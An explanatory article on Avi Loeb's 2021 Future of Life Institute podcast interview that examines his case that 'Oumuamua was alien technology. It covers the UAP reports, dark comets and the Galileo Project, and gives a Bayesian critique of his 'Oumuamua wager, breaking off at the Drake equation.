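# Avi Loeb on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (2021): 'Oumuamua, the Search for Alien Technology and the Great Filter

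## What is this episode, and how does its argument run?

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Avi Loeb on 'Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures* (2021), host Lucas Perry interviews the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb. They mainly discuss 'Oumuamua, the first object from outside the solar system that astronomers had spotted near Earth. It passed through the solar system in 2017, and Loeb thinks it may have been a piece of alien technology. The episode came out on 9 July 2021 and runs for two hours and four minutes.

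The Future of Life Institute (2021) describes itself as a nonprofit working to reduce global catastrophic and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Its main concerns are AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Loeb is an astronomer, but his search for alien technology is relevant to these concerns because it could show what usually happens to civilisations. If most of them destroy themselves, that is evidence about our own chances of survival. In a second interview with Loeb, Perry gave another reason, which is that alien technology close to Earth might itself be an existential threat.

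Loeb was an established scientist long before he wrote about aliens. He earned a doctorate in plasma physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem at 24, switched to astrophysics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and moved in 1993 to Harvard, where he received tenure three years later. He chaired the astronomy department from 2011 to 2020 and was the founding director of Harvard's Black Hole Initiative, according to Mindscape's *Avi Loeb on Taking Aliens Seriously*. By the time he spoke to Perry, he had written nearly 700 research articles and had spent most of his career studying black holes and the early universe.

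The interview centres on Loeb's fourth book, *Extraterrestrial: The First Sign of Intelligent Life Beyond Earth*, published in January 2021, which makes the case about 'Oumuamua for general readers. His peers received it poorly. Paul Rand, who interviewed Loeb for a University of Chicago podcast, said other scientists had called the research irresponsible and even flimsy. Loeb attributed such reactions to resistance to the idea of aliens.

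### Comets, asteroids and outsiders

Comets and asteroids are left over from the formation of the planets. When a cloud of gas collapses into a star, a few per cent of the gas stays behind in a disc around it, and dust in the disc sticks together into larger and larger lumps. Some of these become planets. The growing planets fling others out into the Oort cloud, a shell of frozen bodies. By Loeb's account, it reaches 100,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, about halfway to the nearest star.

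A comet is an icy body that has fallen back towards the Sun from the Oort cloud. Sunlight turns its ice to vapour, and the escaping gas and dust form a tail that points away from the Sun. Asteroids are bare rock because they stayed closer in, where surface ice could not last. The escaping gas also pushes a comet slightly off the path that gravity alone would produce, as exhaust pushes a rocket, while an asteroid follows that path almost exactly.

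A body moving faster than the Sun's escape speed is not bound to the Sun and will leave for good. At a distance *r* from the Sun, that speed is √(2*GM*/*r*), where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* the Sun's mass; at Earth's distance it is about 42 kilometres per second. Comets from the Oort cloud arrive at very nearly the escape speed, because they start almost at rest at the edge of the Sun's gravitational influence. 'Oumuamua was moving much faster than that, so it came from outside the solar system. Loeb's argument starts from his claim that it behaved like neither a comet nor an asteroid, which would be the natural guesses for such a visitor if other stars have debris clouds like the Sun's.

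The Fermi paradox also runs through the conversation. Some seventy years before the interview, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Most stars are billions of years older than the Sun, and Loeb says about half of the Sun-like ones have a planet of roughly Earth's size at roughly Earth's distance. Other civilizations would therefore have had plenty of time to get here, even slowly. Loeb reckons a chemical rocket needs a million years to cover a hundred light years. At that pace it would cross the galaxy, some 100,000 light years wide, in a billion years, less than a tenth of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has confirmed a visit or a signal.

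Loeb finds Fermi's question presumptuous, because it assumes that we are interesting enough to visit. He adds that we could have missed any visitors. Geological activity carries most of Earth's surface into the interior within about 100 million years, so he would rather look on the Moon, which has no such activity and no atmosphere to burn up small objects.

### The argument in order

Loeb begins with 'Oumuamua itself, which showed no tail even though something besides gravity pushed it away from the Sun. He proposes that it was thin enough for sunlight to push it, and so perhaps artificial. He then argues that the consequences of finding alien technology would be so great that scientists should not ignore the possibility. He calls this 'Oumuamua's wager, modeled on Pascal's argument about God.

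Loeb uses the wager to argue for science funding to search for relics, meaning objects that other civilisations made and left in space, and to send a camera to the next interstellar object that looks as odd as 'Oumuamua. He calls the search for relics space archaeology. A radio search works only if somebody is still alive to transmit, whereas equipment can outlast its makers.

Perry brings up the Great Filter as a reason the makers might be gone. This is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter ends up as a lasting, spacefaring civilisation. Loeb thinks the filter is self-destruction, and that humanity may have only a few centuries left unless it changes its behaviour.

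The conversation then turns to the culture of science for a quarter of an hour. Loeb argues that academics reward cleverness over evidence and that their ridicule prevents discoveries. His best example is the astronomer Otto Struve, who in 1952 proposed looking for Jupiter-sized planets very close to their stars. Loeb says the major observatories gave the idea no observing time for four decades because astronomers were sure such planets could not form there. Astronomers found the first one in 1995.

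The conversation then moves to the far future and what other civilisations might be doing. Loeb suggests that advanced societies would migrate to clusters of galaxies, where resources are a thousand times richer. He also suggests that they should sign a treaty against particle collisions violent enough to destabilise empty space. He doubts that anyone builds Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's light, and would instead look for smaller signs of technology, such as city lights or industrial pollution on distant planets.

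Perry asks whether advanced civilisations would converge on kindness. Loeb says it depends on which values prevail in the long run. He notes that aggressive cultures have often survived by destroying gentler ones, so he thinks humanity should listen before it broadcasts. He proposes choosing a moral code for humans by simulating societies under different codes and picking the one that keeps the species going longest. Perry objects that some long futures are worse than others. Loeb would also count happiness, but rank it below survival.

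Loeb ends his argument with governance, calling for international cooperation based on shared evidence and for a standing scientific body to prepare for catastrophes such as pandemics, solar storms and asteroid impacts.

### The companion interview on UFOs

After the main recording, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a preliminary assessment of unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. Perry then interviewed Loeb again for about forty minutes, and the Future of Life Institute published this second interview, *Avi Loeb on UFOs and if they're Alien in Origin* (2021), on the same day as the main episode.

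The assessment documented 144 incidents. Loeb thought its most important statement was that some of the objects were probably real, since radar, infrared cameras, optical cameras or several witnesses had detected the same thing at the same time. He ruled out a foreign power, reasoning that it would be selling such craft or fighting with them, and that American intelligence would have noticed. If the objects did outperform human technology, he concluded, they were either an unknown natural phenomenon in the atmosphere or extraterrestrial in origin.

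The weak point is the condition that an object outperforms human technology. A real object, as opposed to a smudge on a lens, could still be a balloon, and someone has to measure its distance and speed to show that it outperforms human technology. Loeb said that some of the public videos showed motions no human craft could reproduce, but added that he had not had direct access to the data and wanted to see all of it before giving an opinion.

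Loeb guessed that if the objects were alien, they would be autonomous machines running on artificial intelligence. A signal takes four years to reach even the nearest star, so a probe could not wait for instructions from home. He expected such machines to gather information quietly, and thought people might need AI systems to understand what they were doing. Perry wondered why anything so advanced would let itself be seen. Loeb replied that we may be noticing only traces of a larger activity. He also suggested that 'Oumuamua might have been a receiver, collecting signals from probes already scattered on the planets, although in the main interview he had called the UFO reports a completely independent set of facts.

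Loeb's practical proposal was to photograph one of the objects clearly with a telescope one metre across, and he was already talking to private funders. A telescope of aperture *D* can separate details about *λ*/*D* radians apart, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light. For visible light and a one-metre mirror, that is about half a millimetre at a distance of one kilometre, before any blurring by the air. An object a metre wide would fill a picture of a million pixels, each covering a millimetre. A phone camera, with an aperture of a few millimetres, blurs anything smaller than ten or twenty centimetres at that range, which is how Loeb explains why billions of phones have produced no good pictures.

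### What came of the plan

Private donors now fund the Galileo Project, which Loeb founded with Frank Laukien to search for alien artefacts near Earth. It launched publicly on 26 July 2021, though one of its own press releases puts the start in June. The project released data from its first observatory, at Harvard, in November 2024, and Loeb wrote about it in The Debrief (2024) under a headline about half a million aerial objects. The core instrument is a dome of eight infrared cameras that watches the whole sky. Domine (2025), in *Commissioning An All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection Of Airborne Objects*, described the aim as a long-term census of everything in the air, natural or human-made, so that anything odd would stand out.

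The newest results come from three sites near Las Vegas, out of five the project has built. In *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera*, Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues (2026) analysed one week of recordings from May 2026. A single camera gives only the direction to an object, but cameras at separate sites give lines of sight that should cross at the object. Measurement errors keep the lines from meeting exactly, so the software picks the point closest to all of them, giving more weight to the more precise cameras. The team checked the method against aircraft that broadcast their own positions. With three sites, it got the distance right to within 5 per cent for 588 of 593 aircraft.

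The week produced 5.3 million tracks, most of them seen by only one camera. All three sites followed 365 objects long enough to measure their motion well, and none looked anomalous. The team identified 284 as aircraft, 17 were unidentified but flew like aircraft, and 64 were small clouds.

The errors in this study show that a poorly calibrated sensor can be expected to report spectacular manoeuvres. When the team calculated motion from the raw positions without smoothing them, ordinary airliners appeared to accelerate at about 5,000 metres per second squared, about 500 times the pull of gravity. One identified aircraft appeared to fly at 377 metres per second, faster than sound, when its transponder gave 267, because the software had switched between cameras with slightly different offsets.

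These arrays also differ from the tool Loeb described to Perry. Each outward-facing camera covers 50 degrees with 640 pixels, so at one kilometre a single pixel spans about 1.4 metres, which is wider than Loeb's one-metre object. The cameras can establish where an object is and how fast it moves, but they cannot show details such as screws.

### What the official reviews found

Meanwhile, Congress had set up a Pentagon office for UAP, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO). In March 2024 the office delivered the first volume of a historical review, which found no confirmed sightings of extraterrestrial technology (Roll Call, 2024). The Pentagon's press secretary, Pat Ryder, quoted in Universe Today, said that most sightings were misidentified ordinary objects. The secret programmes that witnesses said were copying alien craft either did not exist or had nothing to do with aliens.

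AARO's caseload has kept growing. Its latest annual report came out in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and covers the year to May 2025. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* states that the office held 1,870 reports by the end of that period. AARO closed 370 cases during the year, all with ordinary explanations: balloons, birds, drones, aircraft, a man with a jet pack and, very often, satellites reflecting sunlight.

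The cases AARO could not close matter more for Loeb's argument. Of the 319 reports it received that year, AARO archived 191 because they held too little data to show whether anything unusual had happened, and selected nine for further analysis. Some witnesses near sensitive sites described performance beyond any known technology, but no technical data accompanied their accounts. This supports Loeb's complaint that the data are poor, but it gives much less support to his elimination argument, because nobody can rule out human or natural causes for an object without measurements of it.

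The videos that the Pentagon has been declassifying have the same problem. In *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos* (2026), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu went through all 112 sensor videos in the first five batches. They point out that a camera records only how fast an object sweeps across the view, an angular rate *ω*. The object's sideways speed relative to the aircraft is *ωR*, where *R* is its distance, and none of the videos gives *R*. They could work out *ω* for one clip from 1996, and it was about 2.1 radians per second. By their figures, the clip fits an object 50 metres away and about 60 centimetres wide, the size of a bird, with a relative speed of 105 metres per second that could be mostly the aircraft's own. It also fits an object three kilometres away, 37 metres wide and moving at more than six kilometres per second. They conclude that the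 videos can neither demonstrate nor exclude anomalous motion, and they ask for flight logs, sensor settings and radar tracks.

Scientists who search for alien technology have come to a similar view. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, includes UAP as a logical part of the search but says that current data do not strongly support an extraterrestrial explanation. The Pentagon published an eighth batch of files on 20 November 2026 and has promised more, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026).

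## Does the evidence suggest that 'Oumuamua was artificial?

Nothing that astronomers measured about 'Oumuamua points specifically to technology. Loeb argues that the proposed natural explanations all have major flaws, so an artificial origin should still be considered. His argument depends on how serious those flaws are, and on which of the object's oddities are observations and which are interpretations.

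### What astronomers saw and what they inferred

Telescopes only ever saw 'Oumuamua as a point of light, so claims about its shape rest mainly on how its brightness changed as it tumbled, by a factor of ten about every eight hours. If its surface was equally reflective all over, the area facing Earth must have changed by roughly the same factor. Loeb says that models of the light favour a pancake shape over a cigar shape at 90 per cent confidence, and that the most extreme space rocks known before were about three times as long as they were wide. Bialy and Loeb (2018) were more cautious in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, writing that the viewing angle and uneven reflectivity leave too many possibilities to determine the shape.

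The size is uncertain too, because a small shiny body can look as bright as a large dark one. *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice* (Bergner and Seligman, 2023) uses an estimate of 115 by 111 by 19 metres, which assumes the surface reflected a tenth of the light.

Telescopes found no tail, and the Spitzer Space Telescope set tight limits on carbon-based gases. Loeb concludes that 'Oumuamua was definitely not a comet, since evaporation would have had to remove about a tenth of its mass to produce the push. But the searches covered only some substances. Radio observations could not rule out the release of up to 30 kilograms of water vapour a second, and according to Bergner and Seligman, none of the instruments could have detected molecular hydrogen. The dust limit is harder to reconcile with a comet, because 'Oumuamua shed at most about two grams of fine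 dust a second, less than expected from comparison with active comets.

The push is well established, at about thirty times the measurement error, based on 207 measurements of the object's position between 1.2 and 2.8 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Loeb also argues that it was too smooth to come from a comet's jets. It faded with the square of the distance from the Sun, as sunlight does, whereas jets on a tumbling comet should make the motion jitter, and water ice should stop evaporating beyond a certain distance. The inverse-square law is the best fit, but other rates of decline also fit the data. The published value is an average over times much longer than one rotation, so it is weak evidence about jitter within a rotation. The lack of a cut-off is evidence against water as the only source of gas, but not against substances that escape at lower temperatures.

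Finally, before the Sun's gravity accelerated it, 'Oumuamua was almost at rest relative to the average motion of nearby stars. Fewer than one star in 500 moves so slowly in that frame. Loeb suggests that 'Oumuamua could have been a buoy in a navigation grid, or a relay station. A more ordinary explanation is that the object was young, since stars and their debris start out moving with the gas they formed from and pick up random speeds over time. Bergner and Seligman take the slow motion as a sign that it was less than about 100 million years old.

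### How thin would it have to be?

Bialy and Loeb asked what kind of object sunlight could push this hard. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the extra acceleration was 4.92 × 10⁻⁴ centimetres per second squared, about 0.08 per cent of the Sun's gravity there. The pressure of sunlight at a distance *r* is

*P* = *C* × *L* / (4π*r*²*c*),

where *L* is the Sun's luminosity and *c* the speed of light. The factor *C* is 1 for a surface that absorbs all the light and 2 for a perfect mirror facing the Sun. An object of mass *m* and area *A* then accelerates at *PA*/*m*. At Earth's distance this comes to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ × *C* divided by the mass per unit area in grams per square centimetre. Setting it equal to the measured push gives

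*m*/*A* ≈ 0.093 × *C* grams per square centimetre.

At a density of one to three grams per cubic centimetre, the sheet would be 0.3 to 0.9 millimetres thick, or twice that if it were a perfect mirror. A slab of ice 19 metres thick would be more than 10,000 times too heavy for its area.

Bialy and Loeb calculated that such a sheet could cross some 30,000 light years before interstellar gas slowed it much, and that dust impacts would take even longer to destroy it. The stress from its rotation would be far below what even the crumbly material of comet 67P can withstand. They left open whether an unknown natural process had made the thin material, in interstellar space or around young stars, or somebody had built it. Loeb was less even-handed with Perry, telling him that nature does not make sails.

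The calculation assumes that sunlight supplied the whole push. To show that sunlight can do this, Loeb points to 2020 SO, an object found in September 2020 by the telescope that discovered 'Oumuamua. It also had no tail and was pushed outwards by sunlight. It turned out to be a rocket booster from a 1966 lunar mission, with thin walls and so a large area for its mass. The example proves that a hollow artificial object can move this way, but not that every object that moves this way is artificial. *Two Distinct Populations of Dark Comets Delineated by Orbits and Sizes* (Seligman, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2024) notes that astronomers have also detected radiation pressure on a handful of asteroids.

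'Oumuamua's brightness varied only about tenfold, which is also a problem for the thin-sheet hypothesis. A flat sheet about 100 metres wide and less than a millimetre thick would almost vanish when seen edge-on, so either the sheet never appeared close to edge-on from Earth, or it was not flat. Bialy and Loeb do allow for a curved sheet or a hollow cone.

The measured push was mainly straight away from the Sun, which also fits a dull sheet better than a shiny one. Light absorbed by a dull sheet pushes it directly outwards, but light bouncing off a tilted shiny sheet pushes it at right angles to its surface, and so partly sideways. Tumbling would average out some of the sideways force, but any remainder would bend the path.

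Sunlight pushed 'Oumuamua with less than a thousandth of the force of the Sun's gravity, so as a sail it would have been over 1,000 times too heavy for a star like the Sun to drive it outwards. It approached at 26 kilometres per second, and at that speed the trip from even the nearest star would take about 50,000 years. This is evidence against a working craft propelled by starlight, but not against a wreck, which is the possibility Bialy and Loeb discuss first. Loeb also told Perry that the object need not have been a sail, only something with a large area for its mass.

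### The natural explanations that Loeb rejects

Loeb discusses four natural explanations in the interview. Two of them still rely on the rocket effect but replace water with an ice whose gas the telescopes would have missed.

Seligman and Laughlin proposed in 2020 that 'Oumuamua was made of frozen hydrogen, which evaporates with very little heat into a transparent gas. But starlight also evaporates hydrogen ice, and Hoang and Loeb (2020) argued in *Destruction of molecular hydrogen ice and Implications for 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua)* that a hydrogen iceberg would not last the journey from the cloud where it formed. This objection has held up well. In 2023, Seligman and Bergner accepted that the models based on pure hydrogen, nitrogen or carbon monoxide ice all have theoretical or observational inconsistencies.

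Jackson and Desch proposed in 2021 that 'Oumuamua was a chip of nitrogen ice from a planet like Pluto. Nitrogen evaporates much more slowly than hydrogen, so the chip could survive the trip. But Pluto has only a thin layer of nitrogen, and Loeb objects that making enough fragments to explain the discovery would take orders of magnitude more heavy elements than all the stars in the Milky Way contain. That figure depends on how common such objects are, which astronomers had to estimate from a single detection. If 'Oumuamua was a lucky find, such objects are rarer than estimated and the requirement falls in proportion, but on Loeb's numbers the estimate would have to be far too high.

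The nitrogen-ice explanation still has support. *The evolution of exocomets and their source populations* (2026), a review, states that a nitrogen fragment would explain both the push and the lack of visible gas and dust. It also notes that other researchers have proposed the same origin for a solar-system comet, C/2016 R2, which weakens Loeb's objection that nobody has seen such an object.

The third alternative is that sunlight pushed the object, but that the object was fluffy instead of thin. A loose clump of dust about 100 times less dense than air would have the right mass per unit area if it were around 100 metres thick, which is close to 'Oumuamua's estimated size. Loeb replies that the Sun would have heated such a clump by hundreds of degrees and it would have fallen apart. 'Oumuamua did pass the Sun at a quarter of Earth's distance, where sunlight is 16 times as strong as at Earth.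 Bergner and Seligman are also sceptical of this family of ideas, which they say needs finely tuned ways of forming the object or unrealistic numbers of parent bodies.

The last suggestion, from Zhang and Lin in 2020, is that a star's gravity tore a larger body apart and 'Oumuamua was one of the fragments. Loeb objects that few bodies pass close enough to a star, and that the fragments would usually be cigar-shaped, not pancake-shaped. His objection about shape depends on the light-curve modelling, which by his own figure leaves a 10 per cent chance that the object was not pancake-shaped. A more basic problem is that tearing a body apart explains 'Oumuamua's shape but not its later acceleration, so this idea still needs escaping gas.

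### Hydrogen inside water ice

Bergner and Seligman's explanation came out two years after the interview and avoids the main problem with a hydrogen iceberg. They propose an ordinary icy body, made mostly of water. As it crosses interstellar space, cosmic rays break up water molecules in its outer metres, and some of the fragments form molecular hydrogen, which the cold ice traps. When the Sun warms the ice to between 15 and 140 kelvin, its structure rearranges and the hydrogen escapes, while the water can stay frozen.

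Laboratory experiments support the chemistry. Irradiated ice has produced up to 35 hydrogen molecules for every 100 of water, and the model assumes 30 or 40. Bergner and Seligman calculate that the hydrogen in the outer two to four metres would be enough to explain the acceleration if the body was moderately reflective. In their heat model, the Sun warms the ice enough to release hydrogen down to a depth of between 2.5 and 8 metres, depending on how well the ice conducts heat.

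The observed acceleration requires little gas. At half the density of water, a body of the size given earlier would have a mass of about 64,000 tonnes. Accelerating it at the observed rate, at 1.25 times Earth's distance from the Sun, takes a force of about 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase. Hydrogen leaving at a kilometre per second supplies that force if the body loses a quarter of a kilogram each second. Over the observed part of its path, the body would lose about 1 per cent of its mass, not the tenth that Loeb mentions. Trapped hydrogen also escapes at such low temperatures that the push need not stop where water ice stops evaporating.

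Bergner and Seligman concede that the missing dust remains an obstacle to any explanation based on escaping gas. They suggest that interstellar gas had already stripped fine grains from 'Oumuamua's surface, that hydrogen is too light to carry much dust, and that the dust may have stayed locked in the ice. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a body like 'Oumuamua.

Loeb's published objection, made with Hoang in *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/'Oumuamua* (2023), is that the model left out how escaping hydrogen cools the ice, as sweat cools skin. With this cooling included, they found that the surface temperature was a ninth of the model's and that the gas left at a third of the speed. The volume of ice above 30 kelvin, which they take as the temperature the ice needs to rearrange, was five to nine times smaller. They concluded that too little hydrogen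 would be available.

The omission was real, but the objection looks overstated. Hoang and Loeb also found that the layer above 15 kelvin became only 1.5 to 2 times shallower, and in the experiments that Bergner and Seligman cite, two-thirds of the hydrogen escapes between 15 and 30 kelvin. Freeing a quarter of a kilogram of hydrogen a second would also lower the surface temperature by only a few per cent. Based on Hoang and Loeb's binding energy, it takes about 0.6 megawatts, while a tumbling body of this size would absorb about four megawatts of sunlight. For the temperature to drop ninefold, hydrogen would have to evaporate much faster than is necessary to produce the push, from a surface that never runs out of it. Cooling could still matter metres down, where heat arrives slowly, and Hoang and Loeb call for more detailed modelling below the surface.

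They also object that comets from the Oort cloud receive the same cosmic rays and do not move like this. Bergner and Seligman had already answered this in their paper. Cosmic rays mostly alter the top few metres, so hydrogen can noticeably push only a small body, and 'Oumuamua was at least ten times smaller than the comets whose gas or dust astronomers normally see.

### Dark comets

Since the interview, astronomers have found bodies in the solar system, called dark comets, that also accelerate without a visible tail. Seligman and colleagues listed fourteen in 2024, in two groups. The outer ones are larger, up to about ten kilometres across, and follow elongated orbits like those of Jupiter-family comets. The inner ones are only metres or tens of metres across and follow rounder orbits near Earth's. The team found no dust in archived images of the objects.

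In August 2025, one such body, 1998 SH2, was not where radar operators expected it as it passed Earth. Astronomers had classed it as an asteroid, but Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and colleagues worked out that escaping gas was probably pushing it, then used large telescopes to look for a tail and saw a weak one. Seligman (2026), in *Astronomers catch a 'dark' comet by the tail*, calls this definitive evidence that dark comets are comets, and reports that another team has found a tail on a second one. He is a co-author of the 1998 SH2 study and has long argued that 'Oumuamua was natural. JPL's *NASA Study Finds Near-Earth Asteroid Is Actually Comet* (2026) makes the narrower claim that many of the larger dark comets could turn out to be ordinary comets.

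These discoveries show that escaping gas can move a body whose tail most telescopes would miss, but not that it can produce a push as strong as the one on 'Oumuamua. The outward push on 1998 KY26, one of the inner group, is on the order of a thousand times weaker, even though that object is only about 11 metres across.

It is also doubtful that gas pushes 1998 KY26. Bolin and colleagues (2025), in *Keck and Gemini characterization of Hayabusa2# rendezvous target 1998 KY26*, stress that its acceleration is highly uncertain and that there is no direct evidence of escaping vapour. According to Greenwood's *Dark comet or Soviet probe?* (2026), Korbin Hansen and Masatoshi Hirabayashi modelled its interior and found it too warm to keep buried water ice for long. Farnocchia and colleagues found in 2025 that the forces of sunlight on a slightly flattened rock, without any gas, fit its path better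 than the standard comet model does.

Loeb thinks some dark comets are lost spacecraft, which would give him more cases like 2020 SO. In March 2025, Loeb and Cloete, in *Is the "Dark Comet" 2005 VL1 the Venera 2 Spacecraft?*, matched one of them to a Soviet probe launched towards Venus in 1965. The probe's reported orbital tilt was about four degrees and the object's is 0.2, a difference they attributed to measurement error or a later change of course. McDowell (2025), in *2005 VL1 is not Venera-2*, replied that the probe needed that tilt to reach Venus. Spada (2025), in *"Dark comet" 2005 VL1 is unlikely to be the lost Soviet-era probe Venera 2*, recalculated the object's orbit and checked its distance from Earth at the probe's launch and from Venus at the flyby. He says the results decisively rule out the match. Loeb (2025), in *Comment on: "2005 VL1 is not Venera-2"*, countered that the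 gravity of Venus could have changed the orbit by about the right amount, but this would require the object to have been near Venus on the day of the flyby.

His newer candidate is 1998 KY26 itself. In *Is the Dark Comet 1998 KY26 the Spacecraft Phobos 1?*, Hibberd, Crowl, Loeb and colleagues (2026) note that its orbit resembles that of Phobos 1, a Soviet Mars probe that stopped responding in September 1988. To reach the object's orbit, the probe would have had to fire its engine on the day it stopped responding and again in May 1996. The team had a computer adjust nine quantities to match the six numbers that describe a position and a velocity, so the close match is weak evidence. In a follow-up, *Feasibility of the Phobos 1 Hypothesis for Dark Comet 1998 KY26*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2026) showed that a model of the probe roughly reproduces the object's changes in brightness, but they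 had tuned many of the model's dimensions to the same data. They accept that neither study proves that the object is the probe. The Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 should settle the question when it reaches the object in July 2031.

### What the data leave open

No spacecraft will do the same for 'Oumuamua. Loeb estimated that by the time of the interview it was a million times fainter than when it was near the Sun. Astronomers measured its acceleration but never its mass, and acceleration is the ratio of force to mass. Its track therefore fits either a 64,000-tonne slab of ice leaking hydrogen or a sheet of about eight tonnes pushed by sunlight. Measuring its thickness or detecting hydrogen would have distinguished between the two, but nobody can now do either.

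The ice explanation is still the stronger one, because icy bodies are common and laboratories have made hydrogen inside ice, while nobody has found a natural or alien sheet of this kind in space. Bergner and Seligman expect other small comets, from interstellar space and from the Oort cloud, to accelerate as 'Oumuamua did with little or no visible tail. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, should find enough small bodies to test this. If they move like ordinary rocks, the explanation will be much less convincing. If many of them accelerate, 'Oumuamua will look like a common type of object, though nobody will be able to confirm what it was made of.

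## How should the alien possibility be weighed and tested?

Loeb's plan to photograph the next object like 'Oumuamua could be a good one even if the alien explanation is very unlikely. How likely the explanation is and how much it is worth spending to test it are separate questions, but both Loeb and his critics sometimes treat them as one.

### 'Oumuamua's wager

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Loeb adapts Pascal's view that the question of God's existence is too important to ignore. He says the evidence leaves open the possibility that 'Oumuamua was a technological relic. Confirming this, he argues, would change humanity's religions and its ambitions in space, and might let people copy technology a million years ahead of their own. He also thinks better evidence is within reach, because there should be many more such objects. He concludes that scientists should take the possibility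 seriously and fund the search.

Roughly, a search is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that there is a relic within reach, *d* the chance that the search would find and recognise it, *V* the value of finding it and *C* the cost. High stakes raise *V* but leave *p* where it was. A one-in-a-million chance of something worth a trillion dollars can justify spending up to a million dollars on a search that is sure to find it if it exists. It is still a one-in-a-million chance. Loeb blurs this when he moves from the huge consequences to telling Perry that scientists should treat the possibility as "very plausible".

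Philosophers have long objected that Pascal's argument works equally well for other possible gods with different demands. Loeb's wager has the same difficulty, because many unlikely hypotheses would matter enormously if they were true, and no budget could cover them all. He does offer a reason to favour this one. Humans exist and have already launched probes out of the solar system, and by his count tens of billions of planets in the Milky Way have conditions like Earth's. This makes *p* more than negligible, although nobody knows how often such planets produce life, or how often that life develops technology. He also points out that the next odd object will teach astronomers something even if it is natural. That is a good reason to search the data from survey telescopes, which astronomers build anyway, but a weaker reason to build a spacecraft to chase a single object.

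Loeb complains that his colleagues demand extraordinary evidence but put almost no money into looking for it, which he compares to stepping on grass and claiming that it doesn't grow. He says the US National Science Foundation spent $1.1 billion on detecting gravitational waves, and physicists have spent hundreds of millions on dark matter without finding out what it is. He has a point, because requiring extraordinary evidence is a sensible standard for belief but doesn't help decide where to look. His comparisons are less convincing. Einstein's theory predicted gravitational waves, and astronomers had watched a pair of dead stars lose energy at the predicted rate before the detectors found any. The motions of galaxies show that something unseen is pulling on them. There is no comparable evidence for alien relics, so his argument supports a modest exploratory budget better than a billion-dollar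 one.

Loeb also complains of a double standard: hundreds of physicists work on string theory or the multiverse with no experimental test in sight, and they win awards for it. He asks why a search for alien technology should be less acceptable. This is a fair question about how scientists allocate money and respect, but it has no bearing on what 'Oumuamua was.

Loeb also gives examples of experts who were wrong. Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin argued in her doctoral thesis that the Sun's surface is mostly hydrogen. The leading authority, Henry Norris Russell, called this ridiculous but reached the same conclusion a few years later. In January 2013 a fellow lecturer publicly asked Loeb why he was wasting students' time on gravitational waves, and physicists detected the first one two and a half years later. But Loeb chose these cases because the doubters lost. To learn how often ridicule is a mistake,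 one would also have to count the ridiculed ideas that failed, which few people remember.

### One in a trillion

Loeb counts six anomalies in 'Oumuamua. He says that if each had a 1 per cent probability, multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-a-trillion chance (0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹²) that it was something astronomers had seen before.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the anomalies are independent, and some of them probably are not. For example, if 'Oumuamua was a small icy body leaking hydrogen, the hydrogen would explain both its push and its lack of visible gas. The 1 per cent figures are also round numbers that Loeb assumed. He chose the six features after seeing the object, and any object measured in enough ways will be rare in some of them.

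Even a correct figure would not be the probability that 'Oumuamua was natural. It would be the probability of the observations if the object was of a familiar kind, which leaves out unfamiliar natural objects. It also leaves out how likely the alien explanation was to begin with, and how well that explanation predicts the observations. Bayes' rule combines these:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the data if alien ÷ chance of the data if natural).

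Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an alien origin were one in a million before anyone looked, and that an alien object would have a 10 per cent chance of producing these data. Suppose also that a natural object would have a 1 per cent chance of showing each independent anomaly, and that the remaining anomalies follow automatically from those.

| Independent anomalies | Chance of the data if natural | Odds of an alien origin |
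|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 100,000 to 1 |

With six independent anomalies the alien explanation is almost certain, and with two it is still very unlikely. Each extra one multiplies the odds by 100, so the answer depends almost entirely on how many of the anomalies are independent, which Loeb does not examine in the interview. The 10 per cent chance that an alien object would show a given anomaly is also probably generous, because such an object could be anything from a navigation buoy to a receiver, so the hypothesis does not strongly predict any particular shape or speed.

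Perry asks Loeb how likely he thinks an alien origin is. Loeb answers that it is at least as likely as a hydrogen iceberg, a nitrogen iceberg or a cloud of dust. If these four were the only options, the probability of an alien origin would be at least 25 per cent, but he accepts that the object could have been something else. When Perry presses him for a number, he says that nobody can assign a likelihood to things nobody has seen, and that scientists should proceed without a Bayesian prior.

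This is hard to accept, because giving every explanation the same standing is itself a choice of prior, and here it favours the alien explanation. Scientists also often estimate the odds of things they haven't seen. About a decade before 'Oumuamua was discovered, Loeb himself calculated how many interstellar rocks to expect and predicted that Pan-STARRS, the survey that later discovered 'Oumuamua, would find none.

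Loeb's practical answer, to take a sharp close-up photograph, is better because the photograph would be such strong evidence that people with very different priors should end up agreeing. They would still need a prior to decide how much to spend on getting it.

### Counting relics instead of signals

Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation,

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*.

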